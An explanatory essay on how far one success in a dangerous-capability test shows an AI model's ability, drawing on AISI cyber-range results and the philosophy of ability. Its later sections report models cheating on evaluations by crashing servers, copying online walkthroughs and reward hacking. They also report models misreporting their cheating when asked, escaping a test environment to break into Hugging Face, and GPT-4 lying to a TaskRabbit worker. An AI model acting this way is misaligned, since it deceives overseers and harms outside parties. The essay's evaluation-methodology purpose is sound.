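# What one successful demonstration reveals about a model's dangerous capability

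## How a test run becomes a claim about capability

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Model developers, government institutes and a few specialist firms run these tests. The evaluator sets the model a task in a controlled environment, repeats it several times and counts the successes. On tasks near the limit of what current models can do, the model often succeeds only one to three times in ten tries. Someone then has to describe what the model can do, and companies and governments act on that description.

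### Three successes in ten

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models, published a result of this sort for Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic had announced on 7 April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how AISI tested the model on "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for testing multi-step attacks. This attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has four subnets and about 20 machines, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside it.

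AISI ran the test ten times. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of those runs, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps across all ten runs, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average. Someone who saw only one or two of those seven would have reported a modest improvement.

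AISI wrote that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", provided someone has already gained access to the network. The range had no human defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms on a real network. AISI therefore declined to say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

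A month later, Anthropic had given the institute a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had never completed "Cooling Tower".

### The parts of a test

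A run, or attempt, is one complete try at a task. It begins with the first instruction and ends when the model succeeds or reaches a set limit. The task is what the model has to accomplish, here the whole 32-step takeover. The success rate is the share of runs that succeed. Three successes in ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate, *p*, which is the share of successes AISI would find if it could repeat the run forever under the same conditions.

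A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a scaffold, which is software that carries out its commands, returns the results, keeps a memory and gives it another turn. The model and scaffold together form an agent, which is what an evaluator tests. The agent's results also depend on its token budget, the cap on how many tokens (words or fragments of words) a run may use. On "The Last Ones", the budget was 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it neared that cap, and AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget. AISI also found that models solved about 8% of its shorter, narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

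Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance. It covers the prompts, scaffold, tools, budget, sampling method and any extra training. Two teams that use different elicitation on the same model can get different success rates, and both can be right about what they measured.

A figure such as "3 in 10" applies to one checkpoint in one set-up. Published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the 32-step range varied. OpenAI's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), published with the model in April 2026, gave AISI's result as 1 success in 10. The news site The Decoder reported AISI's count as 2 in 10, and the institute's own post in May gave 3 in 10. The checkpoints may have differed, but chance alone could also explain the variation. A model with a fixed true success rate of one in five would produce one, two or three successes in ten runs about 77%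 of the time.

### Why identical runs end differently

A model given the same task twice can take over a network on one run and get stuck halfway on the other. This variation is partly deliberate. At each point in a text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes every run the same.

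An agent's score can vary between runs even when the settings are identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs by agents on a standard set of 500 software repair tasks, repeating each configuration ten times. The share of tasks that an agent solved varied between repeats by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature 0, one model's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The variation at that setting comes from rounding in the arithmetic, the way computation is split across processors, and the grouping of requests that arrive together. Any of these can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model produces.

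Evaluators who remove randomness by setting the temperature to 0 can also remove some of a model's ability. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with the same scaffold.

A single different token can change the rest of a run, because everything the model writes and everything its tools return becomes input for the next step. A slightly different first command, for example, can return a different list of files, which can lead the model to a different plan. Comparing runs token by token, Bjarnason and colleagues found that pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their length and ended in different strategies. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on ordinary office software, traces this divergence to particular decisions, such as which application to open first, or whether to retry a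 failed operation or move on. Results varied most on complex tasks that spanned several applications, which involve more of these decisions.

If an agent had a fixed 96% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, and one failure ended the run, it would complete about 27% of its runs (0.96³²). At 98% per step, it would complete 52%. This is a simplification, since real agents can back up and try again, and some steps are much harder than others. Still, a model that is good at every part of an attack can fail at the whole attack most of the time, and a small gain in skill can nearly double its number of complete successes.

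### Five claims

People might take the April result to support any of these statements about Mythos Preview:

1. It did this once.
2. It can do this task.
3. It does this task reliably.
4. It can do tasks of this kind.
5. It makes serious harm more likely.

In conversation, and in headlines, they run together easily. Each one needs evidence that the statement before it does not supply.

The claim that a model did something once is about the past, so a single log is enough to establish it, provided that someone has read the log and found a real takeover rather than a scoring error.

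Saying that a model can do a task is a claim about what would happen on further tries under the same conditions. An evaluator therefore has to show that the success came from something the model would bring to the next run too, and the most direct way is to repeat the test. Three successes in ten are unlikely to be a fluke. One in ten is weaker evidence, and evaluators have not settled on how to describe it. When GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten runs, AISI judged, according to OpenAI, that the result "may indicate" an ability to attack weakly defended networks. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which also succeeded once in ten runs on the same range with the same token budget. The two institutes made a firmer claim from the same count, writing in the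 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the success "indicates that Kimi K3 is capable of" such attacks.

OpenAI scores models generously on its in-house cyber ranges, where one success in 16 trials is enough to pass a scenario. By that rule, GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios. GPT-5.3-Codex passed a scenario about getting past a firewall, the later GPT-5.4 failed it, and GPT-5.5 passed it. The skill may have disappeared and returned between versions, but it is at least as likely that the success rate was low enough for all 16 trials to fail sometimes.

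To claim that a model does a task reliably, evaluators must count its failures as well. There is no agreed threshold for reliability, but AISI uses an 80% success rate when it estimates how long a task models can complete. Mythos Preview fell well short of that in April, when it failed seven times in ten, and even the May checkpoint succeeded only 6 times in 10. What a model can do and what it does reliably can differ widely, as shown by results OpenAI published from Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11 challenges in one of Irregular's suites, but its average success rate on that suite was 26%. Either number could appear in a summary as the model's score. Irregular's later report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, uses both kinds of figure. It gives an average success rate of 59% on the same suite and, on another, 20 of 22 challenges solved "at least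 once".

Repeated success on one range cannot establish "It can do tasks of this kind". A model that took over "The Last Ones" a hundred times in a row would have given strong evidence about its ability to attack one network, whose builders arranged a particular set of weaknesses into a path that leads to the end. Evidence about the wider kind has to come from other ranges. In April only one other was available, "Cooling Tower", and Mythos Preview failed to finish it. AISI rightly warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in the range's ordinary IT systems. But the model had just mastered ordinary IT systems on "The Last Ones", and that mastery did not carry over to a second set. AISI also points out that a record of how far a model got does not show whether it lacked the technical skill for the next step or lost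 track of a long plan.

Whether a model makes serious harm more likely depends on facts that no test of the model provides: who can get hold of it, whether its safeguards stop them, how well the likely victims defend themselves, and what attackers could already do without it. Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 and later 6 for Mythos Preview. But Moonshot AI had announced that it would release Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Once that happens, users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies. Kimi K3 may well add more to the danger, even though it succeeds less often.

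### Who makes the claims, and what follows from them

Which of the five a reader takes away can matter a great deal. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview dangerous enough to limit access and to start an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of cyber benchmarks.

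Developers also tie their decisions to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, among other things, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". Rating a model Critical is therefore a claim about a demanding kind of task. In April OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and not Critical, even though it had passed 14 of the 15 scenarios. In long campaigns against real, well-protected software, the model had found promising flaws but had not turned any of them into a complete working attack on its own.

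By December, AISI had built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two new OpenAI models had broken through it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed each time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 per success, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached Critical, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences at once. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of reliability on that network, and because no route was planted, they are better evidence about other networks than results from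 "The Last Ones" could be. They do not establish the risk to the public, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards before the test.

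## What it means to say that a model can do something

After Kimi K3 took over "The Last Ones" in one run out of ten, AISI and CAISI described the model as "capable of" such attacks. Whether one success justifies the word "capable" is hard to settle. Philosophers have long argued over the same question about people, often using the example of a bad darts player who hits the bullseye.

### The argument over lucky success

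According to the success principle, anyone who tries to do something and does it was able to do it. According to the control view, people are able to do only what is under their control, so someone who does something by luck may not have been able to do it. Both views are plausible, but they cannot both be true, because people sometimes succeed by luck. Mandelkern (2024) sets out this conflict in *Chance, Ability, and Control* and sides with the success principle.

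The British philosopher Anthony Kenny gave the best-known counterexamples to that principle in the 1970s. In one, a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Kenny concluded that the player lacks the ability to hit it, since he could not do it again. In another, Kenny can never remember how to spell "seize", so he guesses and gets it right half the time. He thought that whenever he guessed correctly, he spelled the word without being able to spell it.

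The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* discusses a card example from which Kenny inferred that ability is not a kind of possibility. Without seeing the faces of a pack of cards, Kenny can pick out a card that is red or black on request, because every card is one or the other. But he cannot pick out a red card on request, or a black one. By contrast, if it is possible that the next card is red or black, then it is possible that it is red or it is possible that it is black.

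Mandelkern adapts the example to challenge the success principle directly. Alice draws a card without looking and needs a heart or a club to win, so she is trying for red and also trying for black. Whichever colour she draws, she will have tried for it and got it. The success principle therefore implies that either she can draw a red card or she can draw a black one, but Kenny thought both claims were false.

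A simple argument against the control view is that "Susie might try to hit the bullseye and succeed, but she can't hit it" sounds like a contradiction, as it should if trying and succeeding is enough for ability. But people's intuitions about such cases differ, and Mandelkern thinks the debate is deadlocked. To break the deadlock, Mandelkern supposes that Susie is a small child who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws and will throw at 3 pm, and asks how likely it is that she will be able to hit the bullseye then. The natural answer is 0.1%, which Mandelkern's informal polling supports. On the control view the answer should be zero, because Susie certainly has no control over where the dart lands.

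Mandelkern separates "she can hit it" from "she will hit it", which people may confuse, by supposing that there is only a 50% chance that Susie throws at all. The chance that she will hit the bullseye drops to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it seems to stay at 0.1%. In all these examples, the chance that someone is able to do something is at least as high as the chance that they try and succeed. The success principle would explain this, since a claim is always at least as probable as anything that entails it. In Alice's case, Mandelkern gives each colour a 50% chance. One of the two claims is true, and nobody yet knows which. Kenny was right that nobody should assert either of them, but that does not make them false.

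In simple cases like these, the chance that someone can do something equals the chance that they would succeed if they tried. This makes it hard to use the success principle to defend broad claims about AI models. Suppose that Mythos Preview's true success rate on "The Last Ones" was 0.3 in April. Then the statement "Mythos Preview can take over this network on its next run" had a 30% chance of being true, which is too low to justify asserting it. Past successes therefore don't establish that a model can succeed on its next run, even under the theory of ability that most readily counts a lucky success as showing ability.

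### How the other side can answer

Some philosophers hold that ability requires control, which they define as a minimum success rate. Malte Willer requires "a good chance at succeeding". Löwenstein (2020), in *Agentive und andere Fähigkeiten*, summarises a similar view from Jaster's *Agents' Abilities*, on which a person has an ability if they succeed in a large enough share of the relevant cases. Mandelkern objects that Susie certainly falls below any such minimum, so on this view the chance that she is able to hit the bullseye should again be zero. Lowering the minimum to 0.1% does not help, because Mandelkern can suppose that Susie is worse at darts. A defender could reply that the minimum applies to what Susie can do in general, while the question about 3 pm concerns a single throw. This reply gives up the minimum for single throws but keeps it for general ability, which matters most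 in testing, and Mandelkern concedes that general ability very plausibly does involve control.

Boylan, in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, accepts the success principle for the past but rejects it for the future. Once a terrible player has hit the bullseye, we have to admit that he was able to hit it on that throw. Before the throw, "I can hit the bullseye" is a strong claim, and a small chance of success isn't enough to make it true. Boylan imagines a player who never misses the board but often hits the top half when aiming for the bottom, and vice versa. The player knows he will hit one half or the other, but it seems wrong for him to say that he can hit the top, or that he can hit the bottom. If the board had a million tiny regions, the success principle would imply that there is a particular region he can hit on this throw, and claiming that would be an incredible boast.

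According to Boylan, the claim that someone can do something is true if one of their options guarantees success and false if every option guarantees failure. Otherwise, it is neither true nor false until the dart lands. Boylan could therefore read Mandelkern's 0.1% as the chance that "she was able to" will turn out to be true, much as people give "the coin will land heads" a 50% chance while the coin is in the air.

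Santorio argues in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* that when we say a person can do something, we take for granted that if they do it, some state of theirs is enough to bring it about in the circumstances. An expert's intention to throw is enough to hit the target, but a beginner also needs luck. Mandelkern replies that questions usually sound wrong when they take something false for granted. It is odd to ask how likely Liam is to miss another rent payment if he has never missed one, but it does not sound odd to ask how likely it is that Susie can hit the target. Santorio could say that people silently replace the question about Susie with "How likely is she to hit it if she throws?", but would need independent evidence that they do. Santorio's theory has the advantage of applying to machines, because it does not require an agent. For example, steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100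 tons without trying to.

The two sides may also be using "can" in different senses. Schwarz's *Santorio on being neither able nor unable* describes Maisy, who is standing in front of a safe and does not know the combination. She can open it in the sense that she can turn the dial to the right numbers. But there is a stronger sense in which she cannot, because she does not know which numbers those are. Only this stronger sense rules out luck, and it is the one that matters to someone who needs the contents in a hurry. I find this the most convincing explanation of the disagreement, though the weaker sense is very weak.

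In *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz is unsure whether a program that prints random symbols can translate *War and Peace* into English, since there is a tiny chance that it will.

### One throw and throwing in general

Philosophers distinguish specific abilities from general ones. A specific ability is the ability to perform a single act at a particular time, such as Susie's hitting the bullseye with her throw at 3 pm. A general ability is the ability to perform acts of a certain type, such as hitting bullseyes. A person can have either without the other. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet keeps the general ability to serve but has no specific ability to serve now. Susie may have had the specific ability to hit the bullseye at 3 pm and still lack the general ability to hit bullseyes.

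Mandelkern defends the success principle only for specific abilities, and thinks everyone will agree that it fails for general ones. Doing something once does not show that a person can do it in general. This point matters more for AI testing than the dispute itself, because an evaluator who calls a model capable of attacking networks is describing a general ability. The past tense can obscure the difference. Boylan and Schultheis point out in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis* that "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" can simply mean that he lifted it. Similarly, "the model was able to take over the network" may mean only that it did so.

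General ability also involves more than one kind of reliability. *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness* (Kikkert, 2022) distinguishes local control from global availability. A person has local control over an act if they would still succeed in all the situations most like the actual one. An act is globally available to the extent that the person has the option of doing it across a wide range of circumstances. A learner driver might park with full control in one easy spot but be unable to park in most others. Conversely, rolling less than six with a fair die is an option almost anywhere and works five times in six, but nobody controls it. A novice who happens to solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded has neither kind of reliability, only what Kikkert calls a "simple ability", for which one success is enough.

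Kikkert requires success in all of the nearest situations, not just most, because small risks add up. A translator with a small chance of error in each sentence may have a large chance of error somewhere in the text. The same is true of a model working through a 32-step attack.

For a language model, the most similar situation is the same task with different random draws, so repeated runs test local control. Testing global availability requires trying other networks, prompts and tools. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at "The Last Ones", which falls well short of local control. GPT-6.2 Astra's success in all 12 attempts at Zero Energy is good evidence of local control there.

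### Trying, for a language model

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this philosophy to AI. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". More exactly, under some set of background conditions, the model must succeed over a range of examples of the task whenever its output is best explained as directed at X. These conditions include the prompt, the sampling method and the scaffold. Harding and Sharadin treat them as surroundings of the model, although they count a very complex scaffold as creating a new model.

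Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test for "trying", which here does not require wants or intentions. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", the evaluator changes something that matters to the sum, such as replacing 23 with 24, and the answer should change. The evaluator then changes something that does not matter, such as writing "plus" for the plus sign, and the answer should stay the same. A model told to output 57 whatever the question would also get the original sum right, but it would keep printing 57 after the numbers changed, because it was following the instruction rather than adding.

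This test is easier to apply to sums than to a long attack on a network. Runs with the same setup can end differently, so a different output does not show that the evaluator's change caused it. An evaluator would have to compare the targets of many runs, for instance by moving a password to another machine and checking whether the model directed its commands there. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour may not be enough to determine what best explains an output, and that researchers may have to examine a model's internal workings.

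Their procedure for testing a model has these steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and prepare many examples of the task.
2. Run the model on them under several sets of background conditions.
3. Discard the outputs in which the model was not trying to do X.
4. Check whether, under any one set of conditions, it reliably succeeded in the rest.

The more reliably a model succeeds at a task, the stronger the evidence that it can do it, and one hand-picked success counts for little. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text that a real model has produced, including a correct proof or a working attack. If a non-zero chance of success were enough for capability, UNIFORM would be capable of nearly everything that can be done by writing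 text. They think the natural claim that a model must be capable of something because "it just did" it uses a looser sense of "can", which concerns what the circumstances allow.

### Refusals, odd prompts and one success in a thousand

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. On Harding and Sharadin's account, this training mostly changes how often a model tries, and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it does try. Suppose a model refuses in 990 runs out of 1,000 and succeeds in the other ten. Its overall success rate is 1%, but its success rate when it tries is 100%. The first figure helps predict what users will get, and the second helps predict what they could get if they found a way round the refusals. The second figure needs care, since Harding and Sharadin warn against claims about a capability when a model tries only on a narrow range of examples.

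If training worked so well that no prompt could ever make the model try, the account would run into an old problem. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets. She would take one if she chose to, but she cannot choose to, so it seems wrong to say that she is able to take one. Harding and Sharadin think that a model that could never try would likewise have lost the ability, even if an attempt would succeed. They suggest borrowing an amendment from Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and Boylan, on which someone is able to do X if trying some action open to them would lead them to do X. In Mandelkern's example, Susie is in a lift whose buttons for the second and third floors have crossed wires. She can get to the second floor, but only by trying to get to the third. Similarly, a model that never starts an attack when asked for one might still carry one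 out when asked for something else.

Harding and Sharadin hold that a model keeps its general capability even if a perfect content filter stops the model and filter together from delivering any harmful output. By that standard, AISI was right to switch off the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's models before testing the models on Zero Energy, if it was measuring the models and not the products people use.

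On this account, reliable success under one set of conditions is enough, so evaluators may use unusual prompts and look for the one that suits each model best. A success does not count if the prompt contains the answer, because copying explains the output better than an attempt to solve the problem does. Success with a hint shows a narrower ability. If a prompt tells the model which machine on a network is vulnerable, and the model does the rest, it has shown that it can attack a network once someone has found the weak point.

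Suppose that a model tries to do a task in all 1,000 runs and succeeds once. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, it lacks the capability unless it would succeed reliably under other conditions. The single success is a reason to look for such conditions, because the model might succeed regularly with a better prompt or a larger token budget.

The definition has to exclude success that comes from replaying a lucky run. Computers usually produce random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, called a seed, so anyone who saved the seed of the lucky run could often reproduce it. Schwarz describes a similar case, a dart machine whose current state means that pressing its button now would hit the bullseye, and concludes that Bob can hit the bullseye by pressing it. Reusing the seed would make the model's success on one task just as certain. But Harding and Sharadin require success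 over a range of examples, and a seed that happens to work on one network is unlikely to work on the next.

They do not say how often a model must succeed to count as reliable. So even if Mythos Preview tried all 10 times, we cannot tell from their account whether succeeding 3 times means it had the capability to take over "The Last Ones".

### From "it did X" to "it has the capability to do X"

Written out in full, the argument from a single success looks like this:

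1. On this run, the model did X.
2. It was trying to do X.
3. Anything that tries to do X and does it was able to do X on that occasion.
4. So the model was able to do X on this run.
5. Anything able to do X on one occasion has the capability to do X.
6. So the model has the capability to do X.

The log of the run can establish the first premise, and Harding and Sharadin's test bears on the second. The third premise is the success principle, which Mandelkern accepts, as does Boylan once the run is over. Stricter defenders of control do not accept it. The fourth line follows from these three premises.

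The argument usually goes wrong at the fifth premise. If "capability" means specific ability, the premise is true by definition and the argument is valid, but its conclusion is only about a run that has already ended. If "capability" means general ability, the premise is false, even for people who accept the success principle. If "capability" means any success rate above zero, the argument is again valid, because one success proves that the chance of success was not zero. But by that definition, UNIFORM would have the capability too.

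When evaluators say a model can do something, they usually mean something like a success rate above some minimum under stated conditions. One success is evidence of such a rate but doesn't prove it. A success on a single run is 100 times as probable if the true rate is 10% as it is if the rate is 0.1%, so it can reasonably change an evaluator's mind, but the 0.1% rate remains possible.

### Whether danger calls for a weaker notion

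People often ask whether someone can do something because they want to rely on that person. A patient, for example, wants a surgeon who succeeds almost every time. But someone assessing a dangerous model wants to know what might happen, so a model that usually fails may still matter. Harding and Sharadin allow for this in a footnote, saying that the required reliability depends on the capability. With hate speech, for instance, it may be worrying if the model produces it in any situation at all.

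Everyday speech allows a weaker standard. Schwarz points out that it was true to say Usain Bolt could run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he did so only under very specific conditions and had little control over his exact time. Claims about records describe the best someone can do, and claims about dangerous capability are often meant to describe the best a model can do. The same idea underlies the use of pass@k, the probability of at least one success in *k* runs, to measure what a model can do.

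When the concern is danger, there is also reason to relax the requirement that the model be trying to do the task. Reciting memorised instructions for making a weapon does not show that a model could design one, but it still gives the instructions to whoever reads the text. Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to write malware by using a model even if the model cannot write malware itself. For public safety, what people can do with the model is usually more important.

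The standard must be higher than "it could happen", or random text would count as dangerous. A sensible minimum success rate depends on how many times a user could try and how much harm one success would do. The word "capable" conveys none of this, so a claim about danger should include the success rate and the conditions. For example, a reader can judge the danger from "Kimi K3 took over a simulated network with no defenders in one of ten runs, starting from a foothold inside it", but not from "Kimi K3 is capable of attacking networks".

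## What else could explain a success, and how far it carries over

AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 took over a simulated network in one of ten runs. Their report gives the conditions of the test, but readers still have to work out why the model succeeded. It may have had the skill, but a model can also pass a test by guessing, recalling an answer, exploiting a fault in the scoring or getting help from a person. A success is strong evidence of a capability only if the model would probably have failed without it.

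### How much a success should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this idea exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let C stand for "the model has the capability" and S for "the model succeeded". Then:

odds of C after the success = odds of C before it × P(S | C) / P(S | not C)

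P(S | C) is the probability of success if the model has the capability, and P(S | not C) is the probability of success if it does not. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Observing a success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

WMDP, a benchmark from 2024, consists of more than 3,000 four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model that knows the answer to a question gets it right nearly every time, while a model that guesses gets it right one time in four. A single correct answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 4, so someone who gave the model a 50% chance of knowing the answer should raise that to about 80%.

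Now suppose the evaluator asks the question ten times and reports only that the model got it right at least once. A model that guesses afresh each time has a 6% chance of being wrong on all ten tries (0.75¹⁰), so it gets at least one right 94% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.06, and the 50% probability should rise only to 51%.

Blind guessing is very unlikely to complete a long attack. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. Even if each step had only two options and one wrong choice ended the run, a guesser would complete it about once in 4.3 billion runs. Real steps have far more than two options, so a single success is enough to rule out blind guessing.

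A model can sometimes succeed at a task without having the capability being tested, so one success does not prove that it has the capability. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% chance that a model can carry out some attack, and believes that a capable model would succeed in 30% of runs. Suppose also that a model without the skill has a 2% chance of passing because of a flaw in the test. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 15, which raises the 10% to about 63%. If reading the log cuts the chance of a pass through an unnoticed flaw to 0.1%, the ratio becomes 300 and the probability rises to 97%. I made up these numbers, but whenever a task is too long to pass by guessing, most of the remaining doubt is about the test, and reading the log can remove much of it.

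### Luck

Evaluators often protect hacking tests against guessing by hiding a "flag", a secret string of characters that a model should be able to get only by breaking in. CAISI searched its logs from Cybench, a set of 40 challenges taken from hacking competitions, for models that tried to guess the flag from words in the task description. Every model guessed on at least one task, and some guessed in most of their attempts, but no guess was right.

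Luck can still help a model that has some skill. The model may happen to examine the right machine first and complete an attack it would usually have abandoned. Kimi K3 could easily have succeeded this way. It must have had the skills the attack required, since it finished, but it may need a lucky start to use them all in one run. More runs would show how often that happens.

More runs do much less to rule out the other explanations, because a leaked answer or a loophole in the scoring will still be there the next time.

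### Answers the model has already seen

The text used to train a language model can include the test itself. SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark on which Bjarnason and colleagues measured randomness, consists of real faults in public code that programmers have since fixed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, for certain tasks, every frontier model the company tested could reproduce either the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark and no longer showed meaningful progress in real software development.

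One way to check for memorisation is to rebuild a test from material newer than the model's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that that model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. The consultancy noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Memorised answers could explain some of the difference, but the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, and the two scores alone can't separate the two effects. The 39% is the safer guide to how the model would do on a vulnerability that nobody has written about yet.

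A model can also find the answer during the test, which can invalidate even a test written after the model's training ended. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge by looking up the solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. In one log, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for text formatted like a flag and submitted what it found. Agents also found a solution that CAISI staff had accidentally left in a configuration file.

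Looking up a solution can be a fair part of a test, since a real attacker can search the internet too. A published guide to a well-known flaw will also work against a company that hasn't fixed it. But no such guide exists for a newly discovered flaw or an unfamiliar network, so a model that succeeds by looking up the solution provides little evidence about attacks that others haven't already described.

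### Loopholes in the task or the scoring

Evaluators usually score long tasks automatically, and an automatic check can only test for some visible sign of success. On CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a particular known vulnerability in a server and show that it has done so by causing a specified effect, such as making the server stop responding. CAISI found that several models overwhelmed the server with data until it crashed. The scoring program recorded a success, although the models had not exploited the vulnerability.

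Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that such false successes made up at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, compared with 0.3% for online lookups on Cybench. If the 4.8% is a share of all runs, false successes can be a large share of the apparent successes. At that rate, if a model appeared to succeed in 10% of its runs, nearly half of those successes would be false. Even when several models solve the same task, their successes may be false, because models from both Anthropic and OpenAI found loopholes in the same few tasks.

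A model that rarely cheats overall can still cheat every time on a particular task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, reports that o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of its runs across one large set of tasks. On one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it eventually did so in every run. METR suggests that o3 exploited the scoring more often on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function. On a task where the model always cheats, ten high scores in ten runs would be no better evidence of research skill than one.

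Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that did nothing except exploit benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that it scored 100% on six of them without solving a single task. When an agent with no relevant skill is certain to get full marks, a perfect score has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of skill.

Models can cheat without being told to. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined for this behaviour tried to cheat on some of its cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and the rate of attempted cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as 14.1%, though many attempts fail. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI thinks the details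 of training matter more than ability.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, they did not always report them, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention cheating. AISI therefore has people read the logs behind every capability result it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheat has inflated those results. Reading logs takes time, but CAISI warns that checking only a sample may miss cheating because it is infrequent. CAISI uses an AI tool to search all the logs, and people confirm what the tool finds.

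Cheating on an evaluation can also be evidence of a different capability. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They obtained information there that helped them cheat. The cheating made their scores worthless, but breaking into a real company's network is stronger evidence of danger than most simulated tests could provide. An evaluator who throws out a score because of cheating should still ask what skills the cheating required.

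### Help from people

The best-known case of human help comes from a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. OpenAI described the test in the system card it published in March 2023. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

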